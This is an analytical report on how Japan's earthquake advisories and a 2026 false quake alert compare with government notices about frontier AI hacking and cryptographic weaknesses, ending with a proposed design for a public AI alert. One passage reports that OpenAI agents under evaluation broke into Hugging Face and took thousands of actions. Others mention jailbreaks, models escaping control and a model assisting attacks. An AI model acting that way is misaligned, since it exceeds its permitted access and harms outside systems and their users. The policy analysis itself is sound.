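Someone who thought each advisory had a 50% chance of being followed by the event it warned of would expect three quiet weeks in a row only one time in eight, and could reasonably begin to doubt the people who issued the advisories. More than a third of the people in Sekiya's survey put the chance at 50% or higher. The false-alarm effect may therefore depend less on how many advisories end quietly than on how many people misunderstood the probability at the start.

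If so, giving the probability is the best protection against it. LeClerc and Joslyn's results support this, though their players faced probabilities much higher than 1% and quickly saw whether the forecasts were any good. Residents have to take the 1% on trust, so the JMA's reputation matters more than the forecaster's did in the game.

Advisories are less vulnerable than tornado warnings to losing public trust because they are rare and ask for much less. Someone who spends the night in a shelter for nothing has a stronger reason to feel misled than someone who put a pair of shoes beside the bed. But rarity also gives people time to forget, and because the event almost never follows an advisory, a system that has lost trust has few opportunities to win it back.

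### Do people want the next one?

After the August 2024 advisory passed without a major earthquake, Ohtani and Hayashi asked 2,800 survey respondents what should happen next time. Most still wanted the JMA to issue advisories.

| What should happen next time | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Issue it again, with no changes | 904 | 32% |
| Issue it again, with more explanation in ordinary times | 1,178 | 42% |
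| Issue it only if an earthquake is much more likely | 568 | 20% |
| Stop issuing it, because it causes too much confusion | 136 | 5% |
| Other | 14 | 0.5% |

Sekiya's figures are lower but show the same tendency. In the area covered by the advisory, 40% agreed that officials should publish such information even if nothing follows, and 11% did not want information about low-probability events. Respondents could tick as many opinions as they liked, so those who did not tick the first did not necessarily disagree with it. In Tokyo, where the advisory covered only the outlying islands, people who spoke to Reuters for *Japan ends megaquake advisory on Nankai Trough disasters* (2024) also generally supported the decision.

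Ohtani and Hayashi warn that people may have supported the advisory because they had lost nothing from it. That is plausible, since more than half had stopped worrying within three days or had never worried at all. Hotel owners might have answered differently. A fifth of respondents wanted advisories only when an earthquake was much more likely, but seismologists can rarely give such a forecast. With that threshold, the JMA would hardly ever issue an advisory outside the weeks after a magnitude 8 earthquake.

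The surveys give mixed evidence about how people would behave next time. At each probability that Ohtani and Hayashi described, fewer people than in 2023 said they would talk to their family, buy supplies or stay somewhere safe. The researchers took this as a sign that the response would weaken. But more people said they would check their emergency bag, and when the probability was low, the share who said they would do nothing fell by nearly ten percentage points. Some people may also have planned to buy less because they had just stocked up.

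Travellers seem to have become more cautious. In Yasumoto's November survey, 56% of people who had heard of the advisory said they would change or cancel a trip next time, whereas 36% of those with travel plans had done so this time. People overstate what they will do, so the share who change or cancel next time may be no higher than 36%. But there is no sign of a simple false-alarm effect, which would have made people more willing to travel.

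### The magnitude 9.9 earthquake that never happened

The JMA's early warning of 16 October 2026 was an error, unlike an advisory that ends without the event it warned of. It forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of the Japanese scale, in Hokkaido and the north-east. But the earthquake, of magnitude 6.9, had struck 160 km beneath the Kamchatka area, and the strongest shaking in Japan was level 1, in the city of Hakodate.

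The warning set off alarms on millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). An automatic safety system cut power to part of the Tokaido Shinkansen, and trains there restarted at 12:55, a quarter of an hour after the warning. Metropolis' *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) reports that this was the first time the JMA had withdrawn an early warning to the public.

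The JMA had issued mistaken warnings before, but had not cancelled them. In July 2020 its system registered a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the remote island of Torishima as a magnitude 7.3 earthquake much closer to Tokyo, Fuji News Network reported. Nobody in the warning area felt any shaking. An error in August 2009 came from a fault in software that engineers had changed the day before, according to NOWnews' *日本全國嚇破膽！氣象廳誤發「規模9.9」地震速報 8分鐘後急撤回*.

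The October error had two causes. The software first placed the earthquake too far east and calculated its magnitude with a formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan. An earthquake that far away would have had to be enormous to produce the recorded shaking, so the software calculated a magnitude of 9.9. It then moved the source to the Kuril Islands, much nearer to Japan, but still used 9.9 to forecast the shaking.

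A safeguard that rejects data from more than 700 km from the source should have prevented this. Lianhe Zaobao reported that the software had used data from about 1,800 km away. The JMA introduced the safeguard in 2020 and accidentally left it out of a 2022 update, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*. The system therefore ran without it for about four years, and nobody noticed until a distant earthquake exposed the omission.

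The false alarm also revealed a fault that could have cost lives in a real earthquake. NTT Docomo, one of Japan's main mobile operators, failed to send the warning to its customers because of a problem in its own system, Jiji Press reported.

### Explaining a quiet week, admitting a mistake

When no great earthquake follows an advisory, officials have nothing to apologise for, and an apology would suggest that they had predicted one. They should explain that a quiet week was always by far the most likely result. They could also publish a running record, which after April 2026 would have shown three advisories, no great earthquakes, and that the chance of at least one by then had been about 1 in 40.

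Few people seem likely to stop preparing because an advisory has ended. In the November 2024 survey, Yasumoto asked people who had heard about the end of the advisory how they felt. In the provisional results for the area it had covered, 41% were relieved, 29% thought the danger had fallen, and 29% were uneasy about whether they could really stop being careful. Only 4% thought they no longer needed to prepare for an earthquake. Officials can therefore say plainly that the extra danger has fallen.

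After an error, officials need to withdraw the claim, accept responsibility and find the cause. The JMA did most of this well. It cancelled the warning within eight minutes and held three press conferences that day, where it apologised and gradually corrected its account of the error. It also admitted that it could not yet rule out a repeat, according to UDN's *日地震速報誤判9.9強震*. On 17 November it announced that it had repaired the system, as News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reported.

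Some phones played the same sound for the cancellation as for the original warning, which frightened people a second time. The cancellation also took eight minutes, which is slow for a system that gives people seconds to take cover, and by then most people had worked out that no shaking was coming. In 2016, noise at one seismometer produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. The JMA cancelled it in 15 seconds, although that forecast was meant only for specialist users.

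The repair matters more than the apology in the long run, because the JMA had already fixed this kind of fault once and then lost the fix. The agency could regularly test the software on data from past distant earthquakes, including those behind the errors of 2020 and 2026, and publish whether it passed. This would show people who do not understand the calculations that somebody is checking them.

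The public may not distinguish the two kinds of notice as clearly as seismologists do, since the JMA issues both and both can concern an enormous earthquake off northern Japan that does not come. People who remember the October alert as another megaquake that never happened may pay less attention to the next advisory, although the software that failed in October is not used to calculate the 1%. In its next advisory, the JMA should explain in a sentence that the 1% comes from 1,529 past earthquakes.

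## How have authorities warned of frontier AI hazards so far?

Between April and December 2026, officials in several countries published notices saying that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, were getting better at breaking into computer systems and, by December, at finding weaknesses in encryption. The main notices gave no probability or expiry date, and most of their advice covered things organisations should already have been doing.

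### Five notices about hacking

The notices began after the American company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest technology companies a head start on fixing the flaws.

On 15 April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), which said that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. The agency did not name a model or identify the source of these reports, and it knew of no misuse so far. It listed six immediate measures, including fixing serious flaws in systems connected to the internet and disconnecting test systems that could not be secured.

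On the same day, the UK minister Liz Kendall published an open letter to business leaders, which Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quotes at length. Kendall had firmer evidence, because the government's AI Security Institute had done its own tests of Mythos. The institute found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". It also estimated that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, instead of every eight, as they had been until recently. At that rate, they would grow eightfold in a year rather than threefold. Kendall asked businesses to plan for a rapid increase over the next year.

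New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre followed on 23 April with *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, citing "significant commentary in recent weeks" about Mythos. The notice attributed the claims about Mythos to Anthropic and added a qualification that the other notices lacked. It said other frontier models could also find flaws but did not automatically produce working exploits, and that their built-in restrictions could make that harder. The centre gave senior managers eleven questions to ask their security staff.

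Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 1 May of a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix newly discovered flaws. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argued that software makers had neglected old weaknesses for years and that AI would now force them to catch up. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports an early sign that he was right. Mozilla had just fixed 271 Firefox browser flaws that Mythos had found, whereas an earlier Claude model had found 22.

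On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint call to action. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

| Notice | Trigger | Stated likelihood | Audience | Main advice | End date |
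|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 15 April | Reports that AI cuts the time to build an exploit from months to hours | None; no sign of misuse yet | Organisations | Fix serious flaws in internet-facing systems, add stronger login checks, secure or disconnect test systems | None |
| Kendall, 15 April | Government tests of Mythos | No probability; capabilities to "rapidly increase over the next year" | Leaders of businesses of every size | Discuss cyber risk at board level, rehearse incidents, use official security schemes | None |
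| New Zealand, 23 April | Anthropic's report on Mythos and commentary about it | None | Senior leaders and network defenders | Review how the organisation handles flaws, update often, reduce exposure to the internet | None |
| UK centre, 1 May | AI's growing ability to exploit old weaknesses at scale | Expected, with no probability or date | All organisations | Protect internet-facing systems first, prepare to update faster, replace unsupported systems | None |
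| Five Eyes, 22 June | Rapid AI progress, with no single event named | No probability; "not years, it is months" | Leaders in business and government | Reduce exposure, update faster, deal with old systems, tighten access, rehearse incidents | None |

Of the five parts an advisory needs, these notices did best on audience and recommended action, and much worse on likelihood. The Five Eyes agencies gave the shortest time frame but did not make clear what would happen within it. CyberScoop, a cyber security news site, took them to mean that the hacking abilities of restricted models would be broadly available to the public within the year, but the agencies' sentence was about how capable the best models would be. The difference could reasonably change a company's plans, because a powerful model is much less dangerous to it if only a few vetted firms can use it than if anybody can. CyberScoop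 also noted that the agencies did not cite any secret intelligence for their forecast.

Officials also disagreed about who was becoming more dangerous. Kendall wrote that AI could now do work that had required rare expertise, which implies that there will be more attackers. Whitehouse wrote of AI in the hands of "sufficiently skilled and knowledgeable individuals", which implies that existing attackers will do more. A small firm that relies on being too unimportant to interest skilled attackers has more to fear if Kendall is right.

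The Five Eyes agencies admitted that their recommended actions "are not new, but are now urgent". The notices therefore resemble permanent advice, but a greater danger can justify following that advice faster. A hospital might normally test an update for two weeks in case it disrupts other software. If attackers can build an exploit within hours, the hospital may do better to install the update the same night and accept some disruption. Both Singapore's agency and the Five Eyes agencies asked for faster updates, but neither said how fast.

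The missing end dates are easier to defend here than in the American terrorism bulletins. A model that can find flaws this year will still be able to find them next year, so the hazard does not fade like the danger after an earthquake. The patch wave is a partial exception because it should pass its peak once companies have fixed most of the old flaws that AI can find. The British centre could have said how people would know when that had happened.

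More notices followed in the autumn. The NSA, the American code-making and code-breaking agency, lists a 3 September notice about protection against AI-enhanced targeting in its *Press Releases & Statements*. On 4 November the British centre warned that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The warning gave an event and a period, but still no probability.

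### The cryptography notice of 2 December

The December notice concerned public-key cryptography, which protects most connections on the internet. It lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and a phone check that an update came from the software's maker. The most common older systems are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different hard problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, but nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved "post-quantum" algorithms that rely on other mathematics, and governments have been urging organisations to migrate to them.

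On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director published *Joint Statement on Recent Advances in Cryptographic and Cybersecurity Capabilities*. They wrote that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but named neither the companies nor the cryptography. After consulting the companies, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but they wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly.

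The same day, the NSA (2026) released a more urgent text, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, which urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The agency said the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, national security systems include networks for intelligence, military command and classified data.

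Both assessments can be true, because a threat that officials say is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few systems or become widespread later. But someone who read only one of the texts could come away calm or alarmed, depending on which one they read.

In its detailed guidance, the NSA told operators to list the cryptography they use, replace what they can, and plan for equipment that cannot be updated. Operators should isolate and monitor anything they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, reported that operators also had to find and remove several methods that many websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use. The NSA had never approved those methods for national security systems, and it did not say that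 anyone had broken them. It suggested that RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key might serve as a stopgap. The NSA would be unlikely to suggest this if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at every key size, though it may have worded the guidance to avoid giving hints.

Much of this was already policy. The NSA had announced post-quantum measures on 1 October, and Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new national security purchases would have to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January. An executive order in June had set deadlines for the rest of the government. According to Matishak and Martin, these were 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for everything else.

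### Why hurry if the threat is not immediate?

Encryption has to protect data for as long as the data must stay secret, so organisations may need to act long before an attack is possible. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple inequality. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, migration will take y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years. An organisation is already too late to protect all its data if

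x + y > z

A hypothetical clinic whose records must stay private for ten years, and whose migration to new encryption will take four, needs its old encryption to hold for fourteen years. If attackers could break that encryption ten years from now, the clinic would already be four years late, even though nobody can read its records today. An online shop that only needs to protect card numbers for three years, and can migrate in one, would have six years to spare.

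Attackers can collect encrypted information before they have a way to decrypt it. The NSA said adversaries were already storing such information to read later.

An attacker who breaks a digital signature system in 2040 learns nothing from signatures made in 2026, but could forge an update for any device that still trusts the old system. Manufacturers often build signature checks into the hardware, where nobody can change them. A machine bought in 2027 and used for fifteen years therefore needs signatures that will be safe in 2042, which is a good reason for the January rule on purchases.

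The agencies also did not say whether the discoveries had changed z in the inequality. The clinic and the shop can each estimate x and y, but only people who had seen the discoveries could judge their effect on z.

### What the companies found, and what they did not

A few hours after the government's notice, eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) published a short statement supporting it. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) quotes the statement, which added no detail about the discoveries.

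OpenAI and Anthropic later said in their own statement, as posted on OpenAI's website, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

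A weakness in this sense may be a long way from a usable attack. If breaking a key should take 2¹²⁸ steps and someone found a way to do it in 2¹¹⁰, cryptographers would call that a serious weakness, but a supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 41 million years. If the new method took 2⁶⁰ steps, the same machine would need about a second. The companies did not say where their discoveries fell between these extremes.

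Many readers confused these discoveries with papers that Anthropic had published two days before the government's notice. Those papers concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer, and said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. TechSpot explained that the new attack is slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use today. Anthropic still recommends both standards.

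Outside experts agreed that the lattice attack was no practical threat. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the Cryptography Incident Review Group that assessed the work, said the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) quantum operations. By comparison, the observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached the same conclusion about the attack and told organisations not to change their plans, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

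Confusing the two sets of findings could therefore lead to the wrong decision about the new standards. The undisclosed discoveries are a reason to adopt them sooner, while the lattice papers would have been a reason to hesitate if they had described a practical attack.

### Should the agencies have withheld the details?

Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish the details once users have had time to install a fix, often weeks or months later. Organisations will need years to replace the internet's older cryptography, and until they finish, anyone who knew how to break it might be able to do so. Even naming the affected system could help attackers. Mathematicians may spend years on a problem without knowing whether a shortcut exists, and would work on it much harder if a government confirmed that one does.

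Secrecy can give organisations only limited time to migrate, however. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though perhaps not the same ones, and a third company or a foreign government could plausibly make similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Someone could also steal the methods. The case for withholding them is therefore strongest in the first months and weakens later, especially if organisations don't use that time.

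Readers of the December notice could not judge how much to change their plans. A bank with a five-year migration plan learned that it should go faster, but not whether four years would be fast enough.

People speculated about the reasons for the notice. The investor Nic Carter suggested two, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, or the NSA was worried about the lattice research. The companies later ruled out the second explanation but did not confirm the first. A rumour that AI had cracked RSA was spreading before the notice. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks thought it had prompted the NSA to act, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum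 Cryptography* reported. Given the companies' account, the rumour is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The agencies were probably right to withhold the methods, but they could have prevented much of the confusion by saying on 2 December that the discoveries did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Attackers would have learned little from this, since the NSA was already advising people to move to those standards and remove older systems. Readers would also not have had to wonder whether the government was recommending algorithms that AI had just weakened.

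They could also have described the urgency without naming a system. For example, they could have said whether an attack would need a quantum computer, or given a date by which they would want their own most sensitive data off the old encryption. Either would have helped the invented clinic more than the phrase "immediate and widespread". A date was the safer choice, because saying whether an attack would need a quantum computer might have given attackers a useful clue.

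### Headlines, share prices and expert opinion

Some journalists went well beyond what the agencies had written. Tangermann (2026) titled his article *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, a claim the NSA had not made, although he acknowledged in the article that no company had announced such a breakthrough. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But he began by writing that, according to the government, AI was getting closer to cracking the encryption behind "all of modern life", when the agencies had referred only to "some cryptography currently in use".

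Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, also sent mixed signals. He confirmed that officials or researchers had briefed his company, called the news "a big deal" and said there was still time. But he also told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was compromised. That warning was much stronger than the government's assessment, and readers had reason to take it seriously because he appeared to know the details.

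Cloudflare's shares rose by more than 10%, Tangermann reported, and Anthropic's rose by more than 5% in early trading the next day. Investors may have expected more demand for security products, or more interest in a company whose AI could make such discoveries. Technology shares had also just fallen sharply, so some of the rise may have been a recovery unrelated to the notice.

Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Specialists disagreed mainly about how fast to move. Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wanted an immediate switch. Britain's NCSC kept its existing timetable, with the highest-priority work due by the start of 2031. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, asked most users for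 "a measured approach" in the centre's own *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography*. That advice is hard to reconcile with the words "urgent action" in the title, and organisations already following the timetable could continue as before.

### Did organisations act on the notices?

OpenAI and Anthropic have given the clearest public evidence of faster migration. They said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and finish the critical ones sooner. That deadline is about four years ahead of the British centre's date for high-priority work. The two companies were acting on their own discoveries rather than on the notice, but they know the details that everyone else lacks.

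The companies' deadline gives outsiders a better idea of the urgency than anything in the government's notice, but it does not show that every organisation should match it. AI companies hold unusually valuable secrets, including the methods they are now withholding, and they have engineers who can do the work quickly. A water company with thirty-year-old control equipment does not have the same exposure or options.

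There is little public evidence of how anyone else responded. Mozilla's Firefox fixes came before the patch-wave post, so they cannot have been a response to it. Google had already set a 2029 target for migration, and many American agencies were working towards the June order's deadlines, so it would be hard to attribute an increase in migration after December to the notice.

It should be possible to collect better evidence. Companies such as Cloudflare can count how many internet connections use post-quantum encryption, so comparing the trend before and after 2 December would show whether websites switched faster. For Kendall's letter, the British government could check whether more firms applied for Cyber Essentials, the security certificate she recommended. These counts would miss companies that rewrote a plan or replaced old equipment, but they would be more reliable than asking managers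 whether they took the notice seriously.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

AI companies also warned the public directly. On 27 August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter had more than 100 signatories. They wrote that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The phrase could mean six months or three years, so it conveys urgency without giving a business a date to plan around.

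These companies test their models before release, so they know things that governments and outside researchers do not. The December notice would not have existed if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their discoveries to themselves. Officials depended on the companies even when judging, "in consultation with these technology companies", that the threat was not immediate.

But a company that warns about its model's hacking ability is also advertising how capable the model is. Several signatories of the August letter sell security products or offer AI tools for defence. Anthropic had only recently gone public when it published the lattice papers. It was one of the companies that supplied evidence for the government's December 2026 notice, and its share price rose afterwards. By contrast, the hotels that lost money from Japan's megaquake advisory in August 2024 had no part in issuing it.

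OpenAI and Anthropic also defended their research when explaining the December discoveries, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument may well be correct, but it is convenient for companies that want to avoid restrictions, and readers did not need it to protect their systems.

A warning from a company with a commercial interest may still be true, so the best test is whether anyone independent has checked it. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos and confirmed that it was unusually good at hacking, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had discovered. Anthropic gave its lattice papers to outside cryptographers before publication, who agreed with the company that the attack was impractical. The discoveries behind the December notice have had no public review of this kind,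 so outsiders have to rely on the government's judgement and on the early migrations that OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for themselves.

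## How could a time-limited frontier AI alert be designed?

Officials could design a useful public alert for a few frontier AI hazards that last a limited time, such as a software flaw that most users have not yet fixed. They could not simply copy Japan's earthquake advisories. The main proposals for AI early warning don't offer a ready-made design either, because most would inform only governments or threatened organisations.

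### Where the earthquake model fails

Japan's 1% comes from a count of past cases. Officials have no such count for frontier AI, so they would have to rely on expert judgement. Any count would soon be out of date because the models keep changing.

The danger from a model also does not fade like the danger after an earthquake, and it usually grows as more people get access.

Unlike earthquake faults, criminals can read an advisory and respond to it. They could learn from an alert which product is weak, and from its expiry date when defenders plan to relax. Fraudsters could phone people and offer to help them with the alert. The alert might also change the probability of an attack, because some attackers would give up on targets that had prepared and others would hurry to strike before the other targets prepared.

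Seismologists in many countries record the same earthquake, so others can check the JMA's estimate of its size. But the evidence about a frontier model usually belongs to the company that built it. Outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements alone whether it has put its safeguards in place, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Companies also have more reason to disclose impressive abilities than embarrassing accidents.

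Sometimes the company does not know what has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible, according to *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article in the Oman Observer by a former head of the American cyber security agency CISA.

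### Which AI hazards have a time window?

Four kinds of AI hazard end, or at least change greatly, after a limited time. Two of them involve a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the weights.

| Hazard | Window opens | Window closes | How the danger changes |
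|---|---|---|---|
| An incident in progress | Somebody detects it | Responders shut out the attacker or stop the AI agents | Falls as responders regain control |
| A software flaw | Somebody finds it | Most users have installed a fix | Can peak just after the fix comes out |
| Stolen weights | Thieves copy them | Open-weight models are as capable | Jumps if the thieves publish the weights |
| A restricted ability | A company builds a model that has it | An open-weight model has it too | Rises towards the end |

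An incident may last only hours, which leaves officials little time to write an alert, but they have longer with a software flaw. Attackers can often identify the flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix, so an alert should continue until most users have installed the fix.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, as an example of a flaw in AI models. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on similar models elsewhere before the other companies can respond.

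A company cannot take back stolen weights, but the theft matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore roughly limits how long the thieves' advantage lasts.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a company announced a restricted model on 1 March, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability might therefore appear between about 1 July and 1 October.

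Those dates are uncertain because they come from two models and one kind of task, but they still matter to defenders. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explained that open-weight models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards because nobody controls access.

The gap has to be measured again with each new model. That July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without objecting. These results fit the earlier estimate. If frontier abilities double every four months,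 a model 4 to 7 months behind has only about 30% to 50% of the leader's ability.

While an AI ability is restricted, people have the most time to prepare at the start and face the most danger at the end. An alert about it would therefore serve mainly as a deadline for preparing.

### What would the public hear under existing proposals?

Under some proposals, warnings would go only to the top of government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI and giving its director direct access to the President and the National Security Council. The director could send them "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the council's emergency channels. In the Oman Observer, a former CISA head wants company experts and intelligence officials to meet weekly and write a classified assessment for one senior White House official,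 who could order tests or call an emergency response. A hospital manager would learn of the danger only if someone in the White House decided to share the warning.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) also proposes informing the organisation under threat. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not endanger national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours.

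In Ortega's worked example, a developer discovers that somebody has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer tells the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid and gives the attacker's details to the police. The public isn't told, which is reasonable when one organisation can stop the attack. Ortega's definition of an incident would make a good trigger for an alert because the developer has committed itself to the claims in advance. The definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, as Ortega acknowledges, so the agency might have to review each case before release.

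Mehta borrows from bank regulation to propose a system with two layers. In the first, companies and outside researchers tell a government coordinator about dangerous abilities, thefts and signs that a model is escaping control. The coordinator passes each report to a group of specialists, who have agreed in advance on responses such as isolating a network.

In the second layer, developers need stronger safeguards for riskier models, much as banks need more capital for riskier loans. One of the three measures of risk is Effective Compute-at-Risk. For a model m it is

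ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

C is the effective computing power used in training. A is how independently the model can act, and R is how widely it could do harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A very capable model in a sealed laboratory has an R, and therefore a score, close to 0. Mehta sets a minimum R for such models because their reach can grow quickly. If one were stolen, for example, its R could jump overnight.

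Mehta would keep the reports confidential but have companies publish test results and incident counts. The coordinator would also have to respond publicly to a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast the leading companies' models are advancing. The index is the proposal's closest equivalent to a public signal, but a hospital manager could not tell from a rising index what to do or for how long.

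Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, focuses more on what happens after a warning. The paper proposes that a public authority keep a register in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies record what they would do in various emergencies. The public might be able to read the scenarios, but the plans could stay restricted. Officials who had read the plans would have a much better idea of how organisations would respond to an alert.

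Mengesha also warns that false positives erode credibility. That warning is based partly on the flood model by Sawada and colleagues, which only assumed the effect.

The proposal for China has the most detail on telling the public, though still very little. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's emergency law has four phases: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities to test for and which safeguards to add if they find them. This would cover the first two phases. The public is mentioned only in the response phase, after the emergency has begun, when companies would report incidents and risks to regulators "and/or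 the public".

Zhang and colleagues also describe a real public notice from China's national computer emergency team. After many Chinese companies and local governments adopted the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026, the team warned that the agent could misunderstand its users and delete their emails and important data. Readers could act on the warning because it named a product and a specific harm.

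Most governments would struggle to issue an alert quickly, because the information might not reach them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that only about a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30% had similar arrangements for notifying other countries of risks.

### Developers' alert thresholds are not public alerts

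Developers already use the word "alert" for something else, an internal trigger for tightening their own safety requirements. Mengesha lists Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level alerts among these triggers. If a model does well enough on a test of a dangerous ability, staff run further tests or add safeguards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed similar "yellow lines" for Chinese developers.

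The threshold for an internal alert should be low, because a false alarm may lead only to extra testing. Officials need stronger evidence for a public alert, which can disrupt thousands of organisations. A company could therefore be right to raise an internal alert about a model that does not justify a public one. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. That was a sensible reason for Anthropic to be careful, but the public could not have judged from it how likely any harm was.

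Officials should not tie a public alert directly to a company's threshold, because the company would then in effect decide when the government issued its alert. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" that nobody could measure.

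### A hypothetical alert

This example is invented. On 1 March a developer announces a model that only selected firms can use. A government institute tests it and finds that it can break into a common type of gateway, a device that lets staff connect to their organisation's network from outside. The institute tells the manufacturer in confidence, and the manufacturer has a fix ready by the end of May. Officials publish an alert on 1 June.

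| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Government tests show that a restricted model can break into the gateway without expert help, a fix is available, and an open-weight model could match this ability within four months |
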